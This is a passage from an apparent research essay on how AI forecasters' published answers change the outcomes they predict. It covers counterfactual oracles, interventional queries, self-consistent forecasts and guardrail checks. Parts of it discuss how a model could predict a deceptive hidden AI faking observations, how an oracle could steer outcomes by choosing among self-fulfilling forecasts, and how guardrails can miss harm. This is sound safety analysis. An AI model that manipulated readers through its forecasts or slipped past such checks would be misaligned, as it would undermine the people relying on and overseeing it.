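Keeping the answer hidden until the end of 2032 would also take discipline. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to ask again in different words. If they do, the automatic score comes from a world in which people knew the predictor's view. The long wait for a result also makes erasure less useful for measuring accuracy.

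### Other predictors bring the influence back

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict F for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. That prediction may be quite different from the expected value of F when both answers are hidden. A single owner can follow their rule, which is not to ask again, but the rule doesn't help when somebody else owns the second oracle.

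Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but it takes into account that people will see the other oracle's.

The timeline question works the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of automation by 2032 is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. Once a forecast is public, the chance is 30% plus half the published figure, because a higher forecast attracts more investment. One company's predictor publishes 40%. The other company's predictor leaves out its own answer but not its rival's, so it gives 30 + 20 = 50%. The first predictor revises its answer to 55% in response, the second then gives 57.5%, and the figures level off at 60%, because 30 plus half of 60 is 60.

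A single predictor that looked for a self-consistent answer would also give 60%. So two predictors that each leave themselves out can reach the same answer as one that includes itself. When several answers are self-consistent, the pair might settle on any of them without anyone having chosen it.

Rival companies could in principle share one random draw and hide all their answers together. They would have to agree on which questions count as the same and trust each other not to look at the hidden answers. Prediction markets and human forecasters would also have to stay silent. This seems unlikely for a question as widely discussed as when machines will take over AI research. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument covers a single Scientist AI predictor, and they leave interactions among several to future work.

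Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only a world where oracles do not and cannot exist avoids these loops. They add that nobody knows how to train a system to predict such a world.

### Learning that the predictor is absent

Even after someone has chosen which systems to remove, they can suppose those systems absent in two ways. They can condition on the absence, which means treating it as a newly learned fact, or they can intervene, which means setting the absence from outside and leaving its causes unchanged.

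The difference can be large. If no powerful predictor existed in 2030, the reason might be that governments had banned such systems, a war had cut off the supply of chips, or the economy had collapsed. Each of these would also delay the automation of AI research, so an answer conditioned on the predictor's absence would mix the effects of that absence with the effects of whatever caused it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a ban, war or collapse that disrupts AI development before 2030. After a disruption, no powerful predictor exists in 90% of cases, compared with 5% otherwise. This means that 9% of all futures have a disruption and no predictor, while 4.5% have no predictor for some more ordinary reason. Two thirds of the futures without a predictor are therefore disrupted ones. If AI research is automated by 2032 in 5% of disrupted futures without a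 predictor, and in 40% of undisrupted ones, then

P(automated by 2032 | no predictor) ≈ 2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 40% ≈ 17%

P(automated by 2032 | do(no predictor)) = 10% × 5% + 90% × 40% = 36.5%.

The intervention removes the predictor from every future and leaves the chance of a disruption at 10%. Someone who used the 17% to estimate how much the predictor speeds up AI research would wrongly attribute delays caused by a war or a ban to the predictor's absence.

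"If no powerful predictor exists in 2030, something has gone wrong" is a reasonable inference from evidence, while "If no powerful predictor had existed, research would have gone a little slower" is a claim about cause and effect. English words the two similarly, and a user who types "assume there are no powerful predictors" could mean either.

The Scientist AI's interventional queries already settle the choice between conditioning and intervening for released answers. Heitzig points out that the two give the same result if someone hands the predictor hypothetical answers and the predictor has no model of how it would come to give them.

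There is no such shortcut for the predictor's existence, because the money, chips and laws that decide whether a laboratory can build one also affect the timeline directly. An operator could perhaps approximate the case where its predictor exists but goes unused by setting all the released answers to "no prediction". To remove other laboratories' systems, the operator would have to specify an intervention on the laboratories themselves, including what they did instead of building those systems.

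### Asking about a world without advanced AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people condition on the absence of advanced AI. It treats a large language model as a predictor of what would appear in its data. A user can condition the model only on observations, such as a news report, and not directly on facts about the world. The model then infers what would best explain the observation. For instance, if people dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday.

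They wanted a model to predict what human researchers would write about AI safety. The danger is that a brilliant solution dated next year looks more like the work of an AI than of people, and the model might then predict what a hostile AI would write to manipulate its readers. To make this less likely, they consider conditioning on events that would hold AI back, including:

- a natural disaster that destroys chip factories
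- a catastrophic solar flare
- an "AI winter", when money and interest dry up
- a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work.

These are the same kinds of events that distort the conditioned timeline answer. Hubinger and colleagues choose them on purpose, because they want the research people would do in such a world and don't need that world to resemble ours.

This approach has a limit, because conditioning on an unlikely catastrophe can make a hidden AI more probable, which is the opposite of what the user wants. The model may give some probability to a superintelligent AI already existing in secret and faking whatever the user conditions on. Suppose it puts this at 1% and a genuine chip-factory disaster at 0.1%. If the secret AI would certainly fake reports of the disaster, those reports are about ten times as likely to come from the AI as from a real disaster.

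Hubinger and colleagues found a similar problem with the hidden answer. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told that its output was ignored might infer that a deceptive AI had already taken over. Their remedy resembles erasure. People commit in advance to ignore the output if a truly random number takes a certain value, and then condition the model on that value coming up. This makes an ignored answer much less strange, but the model might still assign some probability to someone having tampered with the random number generator. More seriously, other AI systems may predict the model's output and people may read those predictions, so they think it's probably necessary to condition on a world with no powerful AI at all.

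The safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes something simpler with a similar aim. He would ask the system how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease "if there were no AGIs in the world". (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The system doesn't have to think through the consequences of its own answer, because the question is about a world without it. Byrnes also expects the answer to be less alien and less hostile to people than a plan from a goal-seeking agent. His wording suggests an intervention that simply removes AGIs, but a system might still treat their absence as evidence about the world and look for the disaster that stopped AGI.

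Whether a world without AI is useful to ask about depends on what people want to know. A cure for Alzheimer's that human researchers would have found there would work just as well in our world, as would a proof or a good idea in AI safety. But a forecast of when AI will automate research doesn't carry over, because it is about the systems that the imagined world leaves out. Hudson and Treutlein similarly argue that a world without AI might produce useful safety research but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying AGI.

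### What the training data leave open

Even if a user specifies exactly how to remove the predictor, the system may answer about a different world, because training may not have determined how it handles its own influence. Suppose engineers train a traffic model only on mornings before any forecasting service existed. One system learns to predict jams as they would be without a forecast, while another learns to predict them as they would be once drivers have read its forecast. Both fit the training data equally well because drivers had no forecast to read on those mornings. On the first day of the service, the first system gives a 70% chance of a jam, while the second might give 50%, if that is still the correct chance after drivers have seen the forecast.

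This is the underspecification in Hudson and Treutlein's title. They also describe a third possibility, where the system predicts a world in which people consult some oracle but doesn't connect that oracle with itself. Hubinger and colleagues likewise find nothing in historical data that would lead a language model to include its own effect or to leave it out. All these systems have the same training error, so engineers can't use it to tell which one they have built.

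The Scientist AI's design makes this gap explicit. Bengio and colleagues consider only causal models in which a predictor's released answers cannot cause its training data. This is sensible because the answers come later, but it means the data contain no case of this predictor changing an outcome. The predictor has to extrapolate from how people reacted to other forecasts, perhaps including those of its own earlier versions. The interventional query tells the predictor what to suppose about its answer, but does not guarantee that the network has learned to handle that supposition correctly.

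Erasure would help with the hidden answer, because every training update would come from a case in which nobody saw the prediction. The stronger removals have no similar procedure, because nobody can randomly assign a question to a world without oracles and observe the result six years later. Hudson and Treutlein worry that, without such checks, training may favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over realistic ones.

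Engineers might instead try to keep the predictor from knowing that it exists. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer such a system for safety reasons, but they think it would be hard to build. The predictor might work out its own situation just from the fact that machines can make predictions. Keeping it unaware would also make it harder to forecast AI progress, because the data that would let it learn of its own existence are largely the data it needs for those forecasts.

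A predictor with information about itself has the opposite problem. Its existence is evidence that AI has advanced far enough to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a model might treat its existence as fixed, so that every hypothetical history it produces leads to its creation. If it did this when answering the 2032 question, it would put back the system the user had asked it to leave out.

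### Answers that belong to different worlds

Even if all of this works, and every answer is exactly right about the world in which people cannot see that one answer, the answers may still contradict each other. For example, suppose one question asks whether AI research will be automated by the end of 2031, and another asks the same about 2032. The answer for 2031 assumes that people can read the forecast for 2032 but not the one for 2031, and the answer for 2032 assumes the reverse.

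Now suppose that investors pay much more attention to the 2032 forecast, and that reading it makes them build data centres sooner. With invented numbers, the two worlds might look like this:

| World | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 2031 forecast is hidden | **50%** | 60% |
| Only the 2032 forecast is hidden | 35% | **45%** |

Each row is consistent by itself, with automation at least as likely by 2032 as by 2031. But the predictor returns the two figures in bold, which together imply that automation is more likely by 2031 than by 2032. That is impossible, since anything that happens by 2031 has also happened by 2032. Neither figure is an error, because they describe different worlds. The reader lives in a third one, where both forecasts are public.

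The four standing questions have the same problem, though it is harder to spot. The answer about regulation applies to a world where legislators have seen the catastrophe forecast but not the regulation forecast. The answer about catastrophe applies to a world where they have seen the regulation forecast but not the catastrophe forecast. A minister who multiplied the two probabilities, or used one as an input to the other, would be combining figures from two different hypothetical worlds.

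One fix is to hide a whole group of answers at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single random draw to cover many questions, and the oracle's reward is the sum of its scores on all of them. Every answer in the group describes the same world, in which people see none of those answers, so the 2031 and 2032 forecasts would be consistent with each other.

But this only works within one group of questions. If the predictor answers one group in January and another in March, the March answers describe a world in which people have read the January ones. For all its answers to describe the same world, the operator would have to suppose that people never read any of them, which is close to supposing that nobody uses the system.

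## How far answers go wrong when the predictor is left out

A self-removed answer can be exactly right about the world it describes and still be far off about ours. Its error is

error = P(Y | do(answer released)) − self-removed probability,

where the first term is the chance of the outcome Y once people have the answer. On the ring road the error is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the published chance of a jam was 40 percentage points too high. A positive error means that the answer was too low.

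When the predictor leaves out only this one answer, the whole error comes from people's reactions to it. When it leaves out everything it does, the error has two parts:

error = [P(Y | do(answer released)) − P(Y | do(no answer))] + [P(Y | do(no answer)) − self-removed probability].

The left-hand bracket is the effect of publishing the answer, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the predictor's other work, such as helping researchers or blocking other systems' actions. The brackets can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

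The self-removed probability limits how large the error can be. An answer of 2% can be at most 2 points too high, but up to 98 points too low. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example in which the error can reach such a limit. Officials order social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above 50%. There are always few infections with distancing and always many without it. If officials do nothing when they see no forecast, the no-answer baseline is 100%. Publishing it lowers the chance to zero, which makes the forecast 100 points too high.

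*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices. The AI followed a fixed rule throughout, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour moved towards its predictions. This happened mainly when the AI kept predicting two boxes, and its accuracy barely changed when it kept predicting one. The result suggests that people may follow a forecast of one outcome and ignore a forecast of the other, though a box game can't show how large the effect would be in laboratories or parliaments.

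The next three examples use invented numbers to show what makes the error large or small, and when its sign is predictable.

### A timeline that comes out too late

Suppose that without the predictor, the hazard rate for AI systems taking over AI research is a constant 0.10 a year. That is, if it hasn't happened yet, the chance that it happens in any short period is 0.10 times the period's length in years. The chance that it happens within t years is then 1 − e^(−0.10t), and the median wait is ln 2 / 0.10, or 6.9 years.

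Now suppose the predictor speeds up all progress towards automation by 50%. The rate becomes 0.15 and the median wait falls to 4.6 years. A self-removed answer, which leaves out everything the predictor does, is still 6.9 years.

| Within | Self-removed answer | Chance with the predictor | Error in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 14% | +4 |
| 5 years | 39% | 53% | +13 |
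| 8 years | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| 20 years | 86% | 95% | +9 |
| 30 years | 95% | 99% | +4 |

An answer that leaves out the predictor is too low at every date, and the error is largest about eight years out. The predictor has little time to make a difference within a year, and automation would probably arrive within thirty years even without it. The same set of answers could therefore look nearly right after the first year and still be badly wrong about the rest of the decade.

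Experts disagree about how much AI of any kind will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. In the illustration, such a threefold speed-up would raise the rate to 0.30 and cut the median wait to 2.3 years. A single predictor would presumably contribute only part of any such speed-up.

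The predictor might also matter even if AI progress doesn't visibly accelerate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may be needed just to keep AI progress at its current pace. This is plausible because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving steadily. Suppose the rate stays at 0.10 with the predictor but would fall to 0.07 without it. The chance within five years is then 39% with the predictor and 30% without it. Someone who saw no change in the pace might conclude that they could safely leave the predictor out, and their forecast would be about ten percentage points off.

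### A catastrophe forecast that could be off in either direction

The illustration assumes that the predictor can only bring automation forward. But the predictor affects the risk of catastrophe in at least two opposing ways. It speeds up AI progress, which may bring dangerous systems before anyone can control them, and its warnings may lead people to try to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without the predictor, and the predictor speeds up AI progress, which raises the chance to 15%. If people heed the predictor's warnings and remove 40% of that risk, the chance falls to 9%. If they remove only 10% of it, the chance is 13.5%. A forecast of 10%, which leaves the predictor out, is therefore 1 percentage point too high in the first case and 3.5 points too low in the second.

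More generally, if faster progress multiplies a baseline risk b by 1 + s and warnings remove a fraction w of the result, then

error = b × [(1 + s)(1 − w) − 1].

The error is zero when w = s / (1 + s). With s = 0.5, the sign of the error depends on whether warnings remove more or less than a third of the risk. With a smaller speed-up of s = 0.2, warnings need to remove only a sixth of the risk to offset it.

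Nobody knows s or w well enough to say which side of that line the world is on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that automating AI research could strengthen defences as well as weapons, and that safety research may or may not keep up. It also describes an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A predictor could widen the gap by speeding up research or narrow it by helping people oversee that research.

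People may also respond more strongly to a warning when the number in it is higher. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% before anyone responds, and a forecast of 10% leads people to remove 10% of the risk, while a forecast of 15% leads them to remove 40%. A predictor that leaves itself out publishes 10%, and the chance falls to 13.5%. If it had published 15%, the chance would have fallen to 9%. In this version, leaving the predictor out makes the forecast too low and weakens the response to it.

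### A policy ranking that reverses

Governments often want to know which policy is better rather than how likely an outcome is, and one might hope that an error in the probabilities would leave the ranking alone. Suppose a government is choosing between a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model and a licensing system, in which a regulator must approve each powerful model before its release. The invented chances of catastrophe are:

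| Policy | Predictor left out | Predictor in use | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 6% | 9% | +3 |
| Licensing | 7% | 6% | −1 |

The cap looks slightly safer than licensing when the predictor is left out, but licensing is clearly safer when the predictor is in use. A government that trusted the first ranking would choose the cap and accept a 9% risk instead of 6%. The predictor weakens the cap by helping researchers find algorithms that need less computing power, so a laboratory can build a dangerous system without exceeding the limit. It also makes licensing safer, because the regulator can use the predictor's risk estimates when deciding which models to approve.

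Better algorithms have already greatly reduced the computing power needed to train AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Suppose a government caps training compute at a tenth of what a dangerous system would need today. If efficiency triples every year, developers could train such a system within the cap after 2.1 years. If the predictor's help makes efficiency grow fivefold a year, they could do so after 1.4 years.

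The reversal isn't inevitable. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power, so a strict cap might also slow the search for efficiencies. But a good predictor would save some of the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Ord told Wiblin that a moratorium on superintelligence might leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. A predictor could help them get closer to the threshold within the rules.

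The ranking reverses here because the errors for the two policies differ by four points while the policies were only one point apart. If the predictor had raised both risks by ten points, the ranking would still have been right even though every probability was badly wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke have a related notion of a "top answer preserving" question, where giving the answer does not change which answer is best.

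Publishing only part of a ranking can change the order, even when publishing all of it would not. In the toy experiment with 26 fictional companies, a published forecast raises a company's profit by 30%. If the oracle published all 26 forecasts, every profit would rise by the same proportion, so the order would stay the same. If it published only the forecast for the second-best company, that company's profit would rise from 24 to 31.2 and overtake the best company's 25.

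### When the error is small

Three conditions can make the error small. One is that other systems would do the same work. A laboratory that could not use its predictor might give the computing power to coding agents and recover, say, 80% of the lost speed. In the timeline illustration, the rate without the predictor would then be 0.14 instead of 0.10, and the self-removed answer for five years would be 50%, close to the true 53%.

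How far the answers go wrong depends on how much the question removes. Supposing that no powerful AI exists also removes the other AI systems that could replace the predictor. Laboratories now rely heavily on such systems. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Safety and accuracy therefore conflict here, because the world with no powerful AI, which Hubinger and colleagues prefer for safety, is further from ours than a world that lacks only a single answer from the predictor.

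The error is also small if nobody acts on the answer. Wiblin remarked in an interview with Ord that some people in government expect powerful AI soon, but that this seems to have almost no effect on what their governments do. He suspects that institutions resist believing in a radically different future because nobody wants them to change course overnight. This is an interviewer's impression, and a crisis could quickly change how governments respond. Even if officials ignore every forecast, that removes only the effect in the left-hand bracket of the formula, because the predictor can still speed up research.

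Finally, the predictor's effects may cancel. In the catastrophe illustration, the predictor adds five points of risk to the original 10%. If its warnings removed exactly a third of the total, the chance would return to 10% and the self-removed answer would be correct by luck. It would become wrong if either effect changed. Someone who compared the two 10% figures might also wrongly conclude that the predictor had no influence.

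### The wrong world

Heitzig objects that an answer that leaves out the oracle's own influence describes a world its reader is not in. He bases this on the view that people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced, by it, so its influence is the purpose of asking, not a fault to correct.

His example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. The chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 40% lowers it to about 31%, because the answer affects how hard people work and how much money the startup raises. The founder is left about nine points too optimistic, and a better-informed oracle of the same kind would have given her the same 40%.

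Similarly, Bengio and colleagues (2026) want the predictions a system releases to be self-consistent, and they describe such predictions as more accurate.

The objection is even stronger when the question leaves out the whole predictor. If a minister asks what would happen in a world where nobody uses it, the premise is false even before she reads the answer, because laboratories are already using it. But Heitzig's argument applies only when the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, and it assumes that they want to know what will happen. Readers could want at least three other things, and a self-removed answer can help with each.

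### What a self-removed answer can still do

A forecast that leaves out its own effects can serve as a baseline for deciding whether to act. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a school that uses students' past results to predict whether they will graduate if nothing changes, and gives extra help to those who probably won't. The forecast is useful because it leaves out the effect of that help. If most of these students then graduate, the forecasts will look wrong, even though the school used them well. However, the baseline shows which students are most at risk of not graduating, and they aren't always the ones who would gain most from help.

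Someone who wants a baseline must choose which of the predictor's effects to leave out. In the catastrophe illustration, a minister may want to know the risk if nobody heeds the warning. The predictor puts that risk at 15% when it leaves out only the effects of its warnings. If it leaves out the effects of everything it does, it gives 10%, which is the risk in a world where research is slower. Ignoring the forecast wouldn't slow research, so 10% is the wrong baseline for her.

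An answer that leaves out the predictor can also help measure the predictor's effect, because the answer's error is that effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) represents a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted coin whose weight, p*(x, ŷ), depends on both the case x and the prediction ŷ given for it. If changing ŷ while keeping x the same changes the weight, the prediction has an effect. In principle, the Scientist AI could estimate this effect itself with two interventional queries, one that sets the released answer to a number and one that sets it to "no prediction". The difference between the two replies is the estimated effect of publishing that number.

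The guardrail makes nearly the same comparison when it checks an answer for harm. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest that a second copy of the system could do this check without altering the first copy's prediction. But checking answers one at a time can miss most of the effect. In the case where people heed the warnings only a little, publishing them lowers the risk from 15% to 13.5%, so the guardrail would rightly allow them. The predictor as a whole still raises the risk from 10% to 13.5%, because it also helps with research. That help might consist of thousands of answers that each add too little risk to reach the guardrail's threshold.

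Measuring the effect on research also requires data that few outsiders have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the most informative records of AI's role in research, such as internal productivity figures, belong to the laboratories. Much of the public evidence comes from their own researchers, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

The third use is as a lower bound. If the predictor can only bring automation forward, the true chance of automation within five years is at least the self-removed 39%. An official who would start preparing at 35% can act on this, but one who would wait for 50% learns much less, because the true chance could be above or below 50%.

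A bound fails if people misjudge the direction of the predictor's effect, which even experienced people can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which developers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24%. Afterwards they still thought the tools had sped them up by 20%, but they had worked more slowly with them. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%. Those tools are now old, but someone in early 2025 who relied on the developers' impressions would have mistaken a ceiling for a floor when forecasting their output without AI. A predictor could also slow AI progress in other ways, for example by provoking opposition that leads to restrictive laws.

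For reactions to the answer itself, Heitzig proves a result that helps. It uses the reaction function g, which gives for each announced probability p the probability g(p) that then holds. Suppose that g is continuous and that a higher announcement never lowers the resulting chance. Then if someone announces the no-answer baseline, replaces it with the chance that results, announces that, and so on, the figures move steadily in one direction towards a self-consistent answer. The baseline is one end of the range they cover. (Heitzig goes on to use the whole range as the oracle's answer, which requires a further condition on how people react to ranges.)

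The result doesn't show whether the baseline is a floor or a ceiling. In the earlier example of investors who react to a published timeline, the chance climbs from 40% towards 60%, so the baseline is a floor. The founder's chance also starts at 40%, but it falls to 31% and eventually to 10%, so for her the baseline is a ceiling. In both cases a higher forecast raises the chance, but the investors find 40% encouraging and the founder finds it discouraging. Someone has to find out how people react to the baseline before using it as a bound. The ring road doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because a higher announced chance of a jam makes a jam less likely.

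### Which answers are usable

For the four standing questions, a lot depends on whether the predictor leaves out one answer or everything it does.

A timeline answer that leaves out everything the predictor does is biased, probably toward putting automation too late, since the predictor's largest effect is likely to be faster research. Someone confident that opposition won't outweigh this effect can treat the answer as a lower bound on the pace of progress. If the predictor leaves out only the effects of the answer itself, the answer still accounts for the predictor's help with research and is usable for the next few years, before any investment it attracts could pay off.

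The answer about the race is uninformative under either removal, because a forecast about rivals may determine what a laboratory's executives decide. A bleak forecast can come true even when everyone would prefer that it didn't. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of shares, whose holders would all prefer the price to rise, but each one who hears that it will fall is better off selling. A laboratory that expects its rivals to skip their tests is in much the same position. The forecast could also have the opposite effect, if it alarmed the laboratories into agreeing on a minimum set of tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst ones to ask when people will see the answer, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

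Self-removal is best suited to forecasting whether a given AI law will pass. Forecasts seem to have little effect on legislators so far, faster research affects them only indirectly, and some readers want the baseline for its own sake. The answer is usable unless the vote is close enough for a few readers to decide it. The same isn't true when the question is which law would work best, because self-removal may bias the answer by different amounts for different laws, as it did for the cap and the licensing system.

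An estimate of the chance of catastrophe that leaves out everything the predictor does is uninformative about what will happen, because we don't know whether it is too high or too low. Leaving out only the warning gives a more useful number, which is 15% in the illustration. If warnings can only reduce the risk, the true chance is at most 15%. A minister who used that number as a ceiling would have to be confident that publishing it wouldn't increase the risk, for instance by convincing another government that its rivals were close to a decisive weapon and that it had to catch up.

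## Answers that take their own effect into account

Leaving the predictor out works badly for a question like the race, where the forecast itself may determine what laboratories do. The main alternative is to account for the forecast's effect. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor forecast what would happen after each possible answer, and then picks one. Bengio and colleagues design the Scientist AI this way. The chosen forecast can then remain true after people read it. But some questions have several such forecasts, so the choice among them affects what happens, and other questions have none.

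### Asking what each answer would do

Before seven in the morning, the traffic service could go through the numbers it might publish and estimate the chance of a jam after each one. With invented figures that fit the earlier ones, it might find:

| Published forecast | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 30% |

The first row is the no-answer baseline, and each other row is the reply to an interventional query with a different q. Only the answer of 50% is still correct after drivers read it. The service works through the other rows in private, so drivers never see them.

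The service could instead ask its predictor directly for the chance of a jam once people have read the reply. But the correct reply would then depend on the reply itself. If several replies were consistent with their own effects, something inside the predictor would determine which one it gave. An interventional query avoids this by fixing the published number, q, in advance, so it has one correct reply however strongly people react. The scaffold, rather than the predictor, chooses q.

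To prepare the predictor for such queries, Bengio and colleagues suggest training it partly on statements in do-notation, for example ones generated from small pieces of causal models. They also suggest adding results from toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome. One example would be a coin whose bias depends on the announced chance of heads. When these exercises include the predictor's released answers, no training signal may pass back through those answers, since that could favour answers with convenient effects.

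### Forecasts that stay true

Once it has the replies, the scaffold looks for a number that meets a consistency condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

The released number q must equal the predictor's estimate of the chance of y, given that people read q. In terms of the reaction function, g(p) = p. On a graph of the resulting probability against the announced probability, self-consistent answers are the points where the curve of g meets the diagonal. In the earlier example of investors who react to a published timeline, the chance of automation is 30% plus half the published figure, so the curve meets the diagonal once, at 60%.

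Economists have long studied this condition. Allowing for people's reactions seemed to trap a forecaster in an endless regress. If the traffic service publishes 70%, the chance of a jam falls to 30%. If it corrects the forecast to 30%, drivers return to the ring road and the chance rises to 70% again. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast can still exist. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out the proof's assumptions. The predicted quantity must lie between finite limits, and the reaction function must be continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

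A single probability must lie between 0 and 1. When the forecaster announces 0, the resulting chance can't be below 0, so the curve of g starts on or above the diagonal. When she announces 1, the chance can't exceed 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology. Simon applied the same reasoning to election forecasts in 1954.

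The theorem shows only that a correct number exists. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani complain that he misread it as meaning that a forecaster who keeps correcting herself will eventually catch up with her audience. On the ring road, successive corrections would alternate between 70% and 30% forever, and the service would find 50% only if it searched for it.

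Critics usually question the proof's assumptions. Harel accepts that the proof is logically sound but argues that the continuity assumption fails in many real cases, and cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's suggestion that the theorem, though valid, may apply to no real cases. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

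Two self-removed answers may contradict each other because they describe different worlds. When a solution exists, this method can fix that. The theorem extends to many quantities at once, so a scaffold could look for a set of forecasts that are all correct when people read all of them. The forecasts for 2031 and 2032 would then describe the same world, and the scaffold could no longer give automation a higher probability by 2031 than by 2032. Bengio and colleagues state their condition for one answer at a time, so a scaffold would have to extend it to sets of answers. The search also grows quickly with the number of questions. With 101 whole percentages for each of the four standing questions, there are about 104 million combinations.

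### A race with three correct forecasts

The race question shows what happens when several forecasts would come true. Suppose that executives who read a low chance of a laboratory skipping its safety tests expect their rivals to be careful, and take care themselves. If they read a high one, they expect everyone to rush. With invented numbers, the chance that the trailing laboratory releases its model before finishing its tests is

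- 15% for any forecast up to 40%
- 85% for any forecast of 60% or more
- in between, a figure that rises steadily from 15% to 85%, by 3.5 points for each extra point in the forecast.

This curve meets the diagonal three times, at 15%, 50% and 85%. (At 50%, the chance is 15 + 3.5 × 10 = 50.) Each of these forecasts is exactly right if the scaffold releases it. The laboratories would probably finish their tests if it released 15% and race if it released 85%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the chance of a race would be 70 percentage points higher with the second.

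The 50% forecast is less stable than the other two. If the scaffold announced 51% by mistake, the chance would become 53.5%, and repeatedly correcting the forecast to match would raise it to 85%. A small error at 15% does no harm, because every forecast up to 40% produces the same 15% chance.

Bengio and colleagues give a toy example that leaves the system even more choice. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up is whatever chance the system announces, provided the announcement is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is therefore self-consistent. A system could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. This would drive the number towards 10 while every forecast remained accurate.

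A predictor that treated the two directions alike couldn't do this, because any pull towards 10 on one side of zero would come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The paper requires this kind of symmetry only of the training process, since a predictor that is still learning makes lopsided errors. So even here, much depends on how the scaffold chooses among accurate answers.

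### A warning that makes itself false

Some questions have no self-consistent answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments will pause the most dangerous AI development if the predictor puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% or more. The risk is 5% with a pause and 30% without one. Any forecast below 20% is too low, because nobody pauses and the risk is 30%. Any forecast of 20% or more is too high, because the pause lowers the risk to 5%. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem doesn't apply, because the reaction function jumps at 20%.

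For such cases, Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can release a number that roughly minimises the gap between the forecast and the outcome it leads to.

| Announced risk | Pause | Actual risk | Mismatch in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 30% | 25 |
| 15% | No | 30% | 15 |
| 19% | No | 30% | 11 |
| 20% | Yes | 5% | 15 |
| 30% | Yes | 5% | 25 |

Among whole percentages, the smallest mismatch is at 19%. If the scaffold can use decimals, it will release a figure just under 20%, such as 19.9% or 19.99%. The fallback therefore prevents the pause and leaves the risk at 30%, when a forecast of 20% would have cut it to 5%. This happens even though the predictor has not malfunctioned and nobody wanted the result, because the rule chooses between forecasts only by the size of their errors, not by their consequences.

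The guardrail, which compares releasing a number with staying silent, might not catch this. If governments don't pause when the predictor stays silent, the risk is 30% either way, so releasing the 19% forecast adds no risk and passes the check. If governments would have paused in response to silence, the guardrail could block the forecast, because releasing it would raise the risk from 5% to 30%. The comparison works only when silence is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis.

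The scaffold could release 20% instead and get the pause, but that figure would be four times the risk it expected to follow. Governments would eventually notice that warnings of 20% came with a real risk of 5%. They might then wait for a forecast of 40% before pausing, which would change the reaction function that the scaffold had relied on.

Choosing the forecast by lottery would make it right on average. If the scaffold released 20% four times in ten and 19.9% the other six, the average risk would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, almost exactly the average forecast of 19.94%. Any result that guarantees accurate social prediction in every case, as Perdomo's does, must either use a weaker sense of accuracy, such as this one, or exclude sudden jumps. Being right on average helps little when the world makes a decision only once, and few people would want a random draw to decide whether there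 is a pause.

Governments would be unlikely to agree on exactly 20%, so a gradual response is more realistic. Suppose the chance of a pause rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 10% to certainty at 30%. Between those points,

g(p) = 0.30 − 0.25 × (p − 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.425 − 1.25p.

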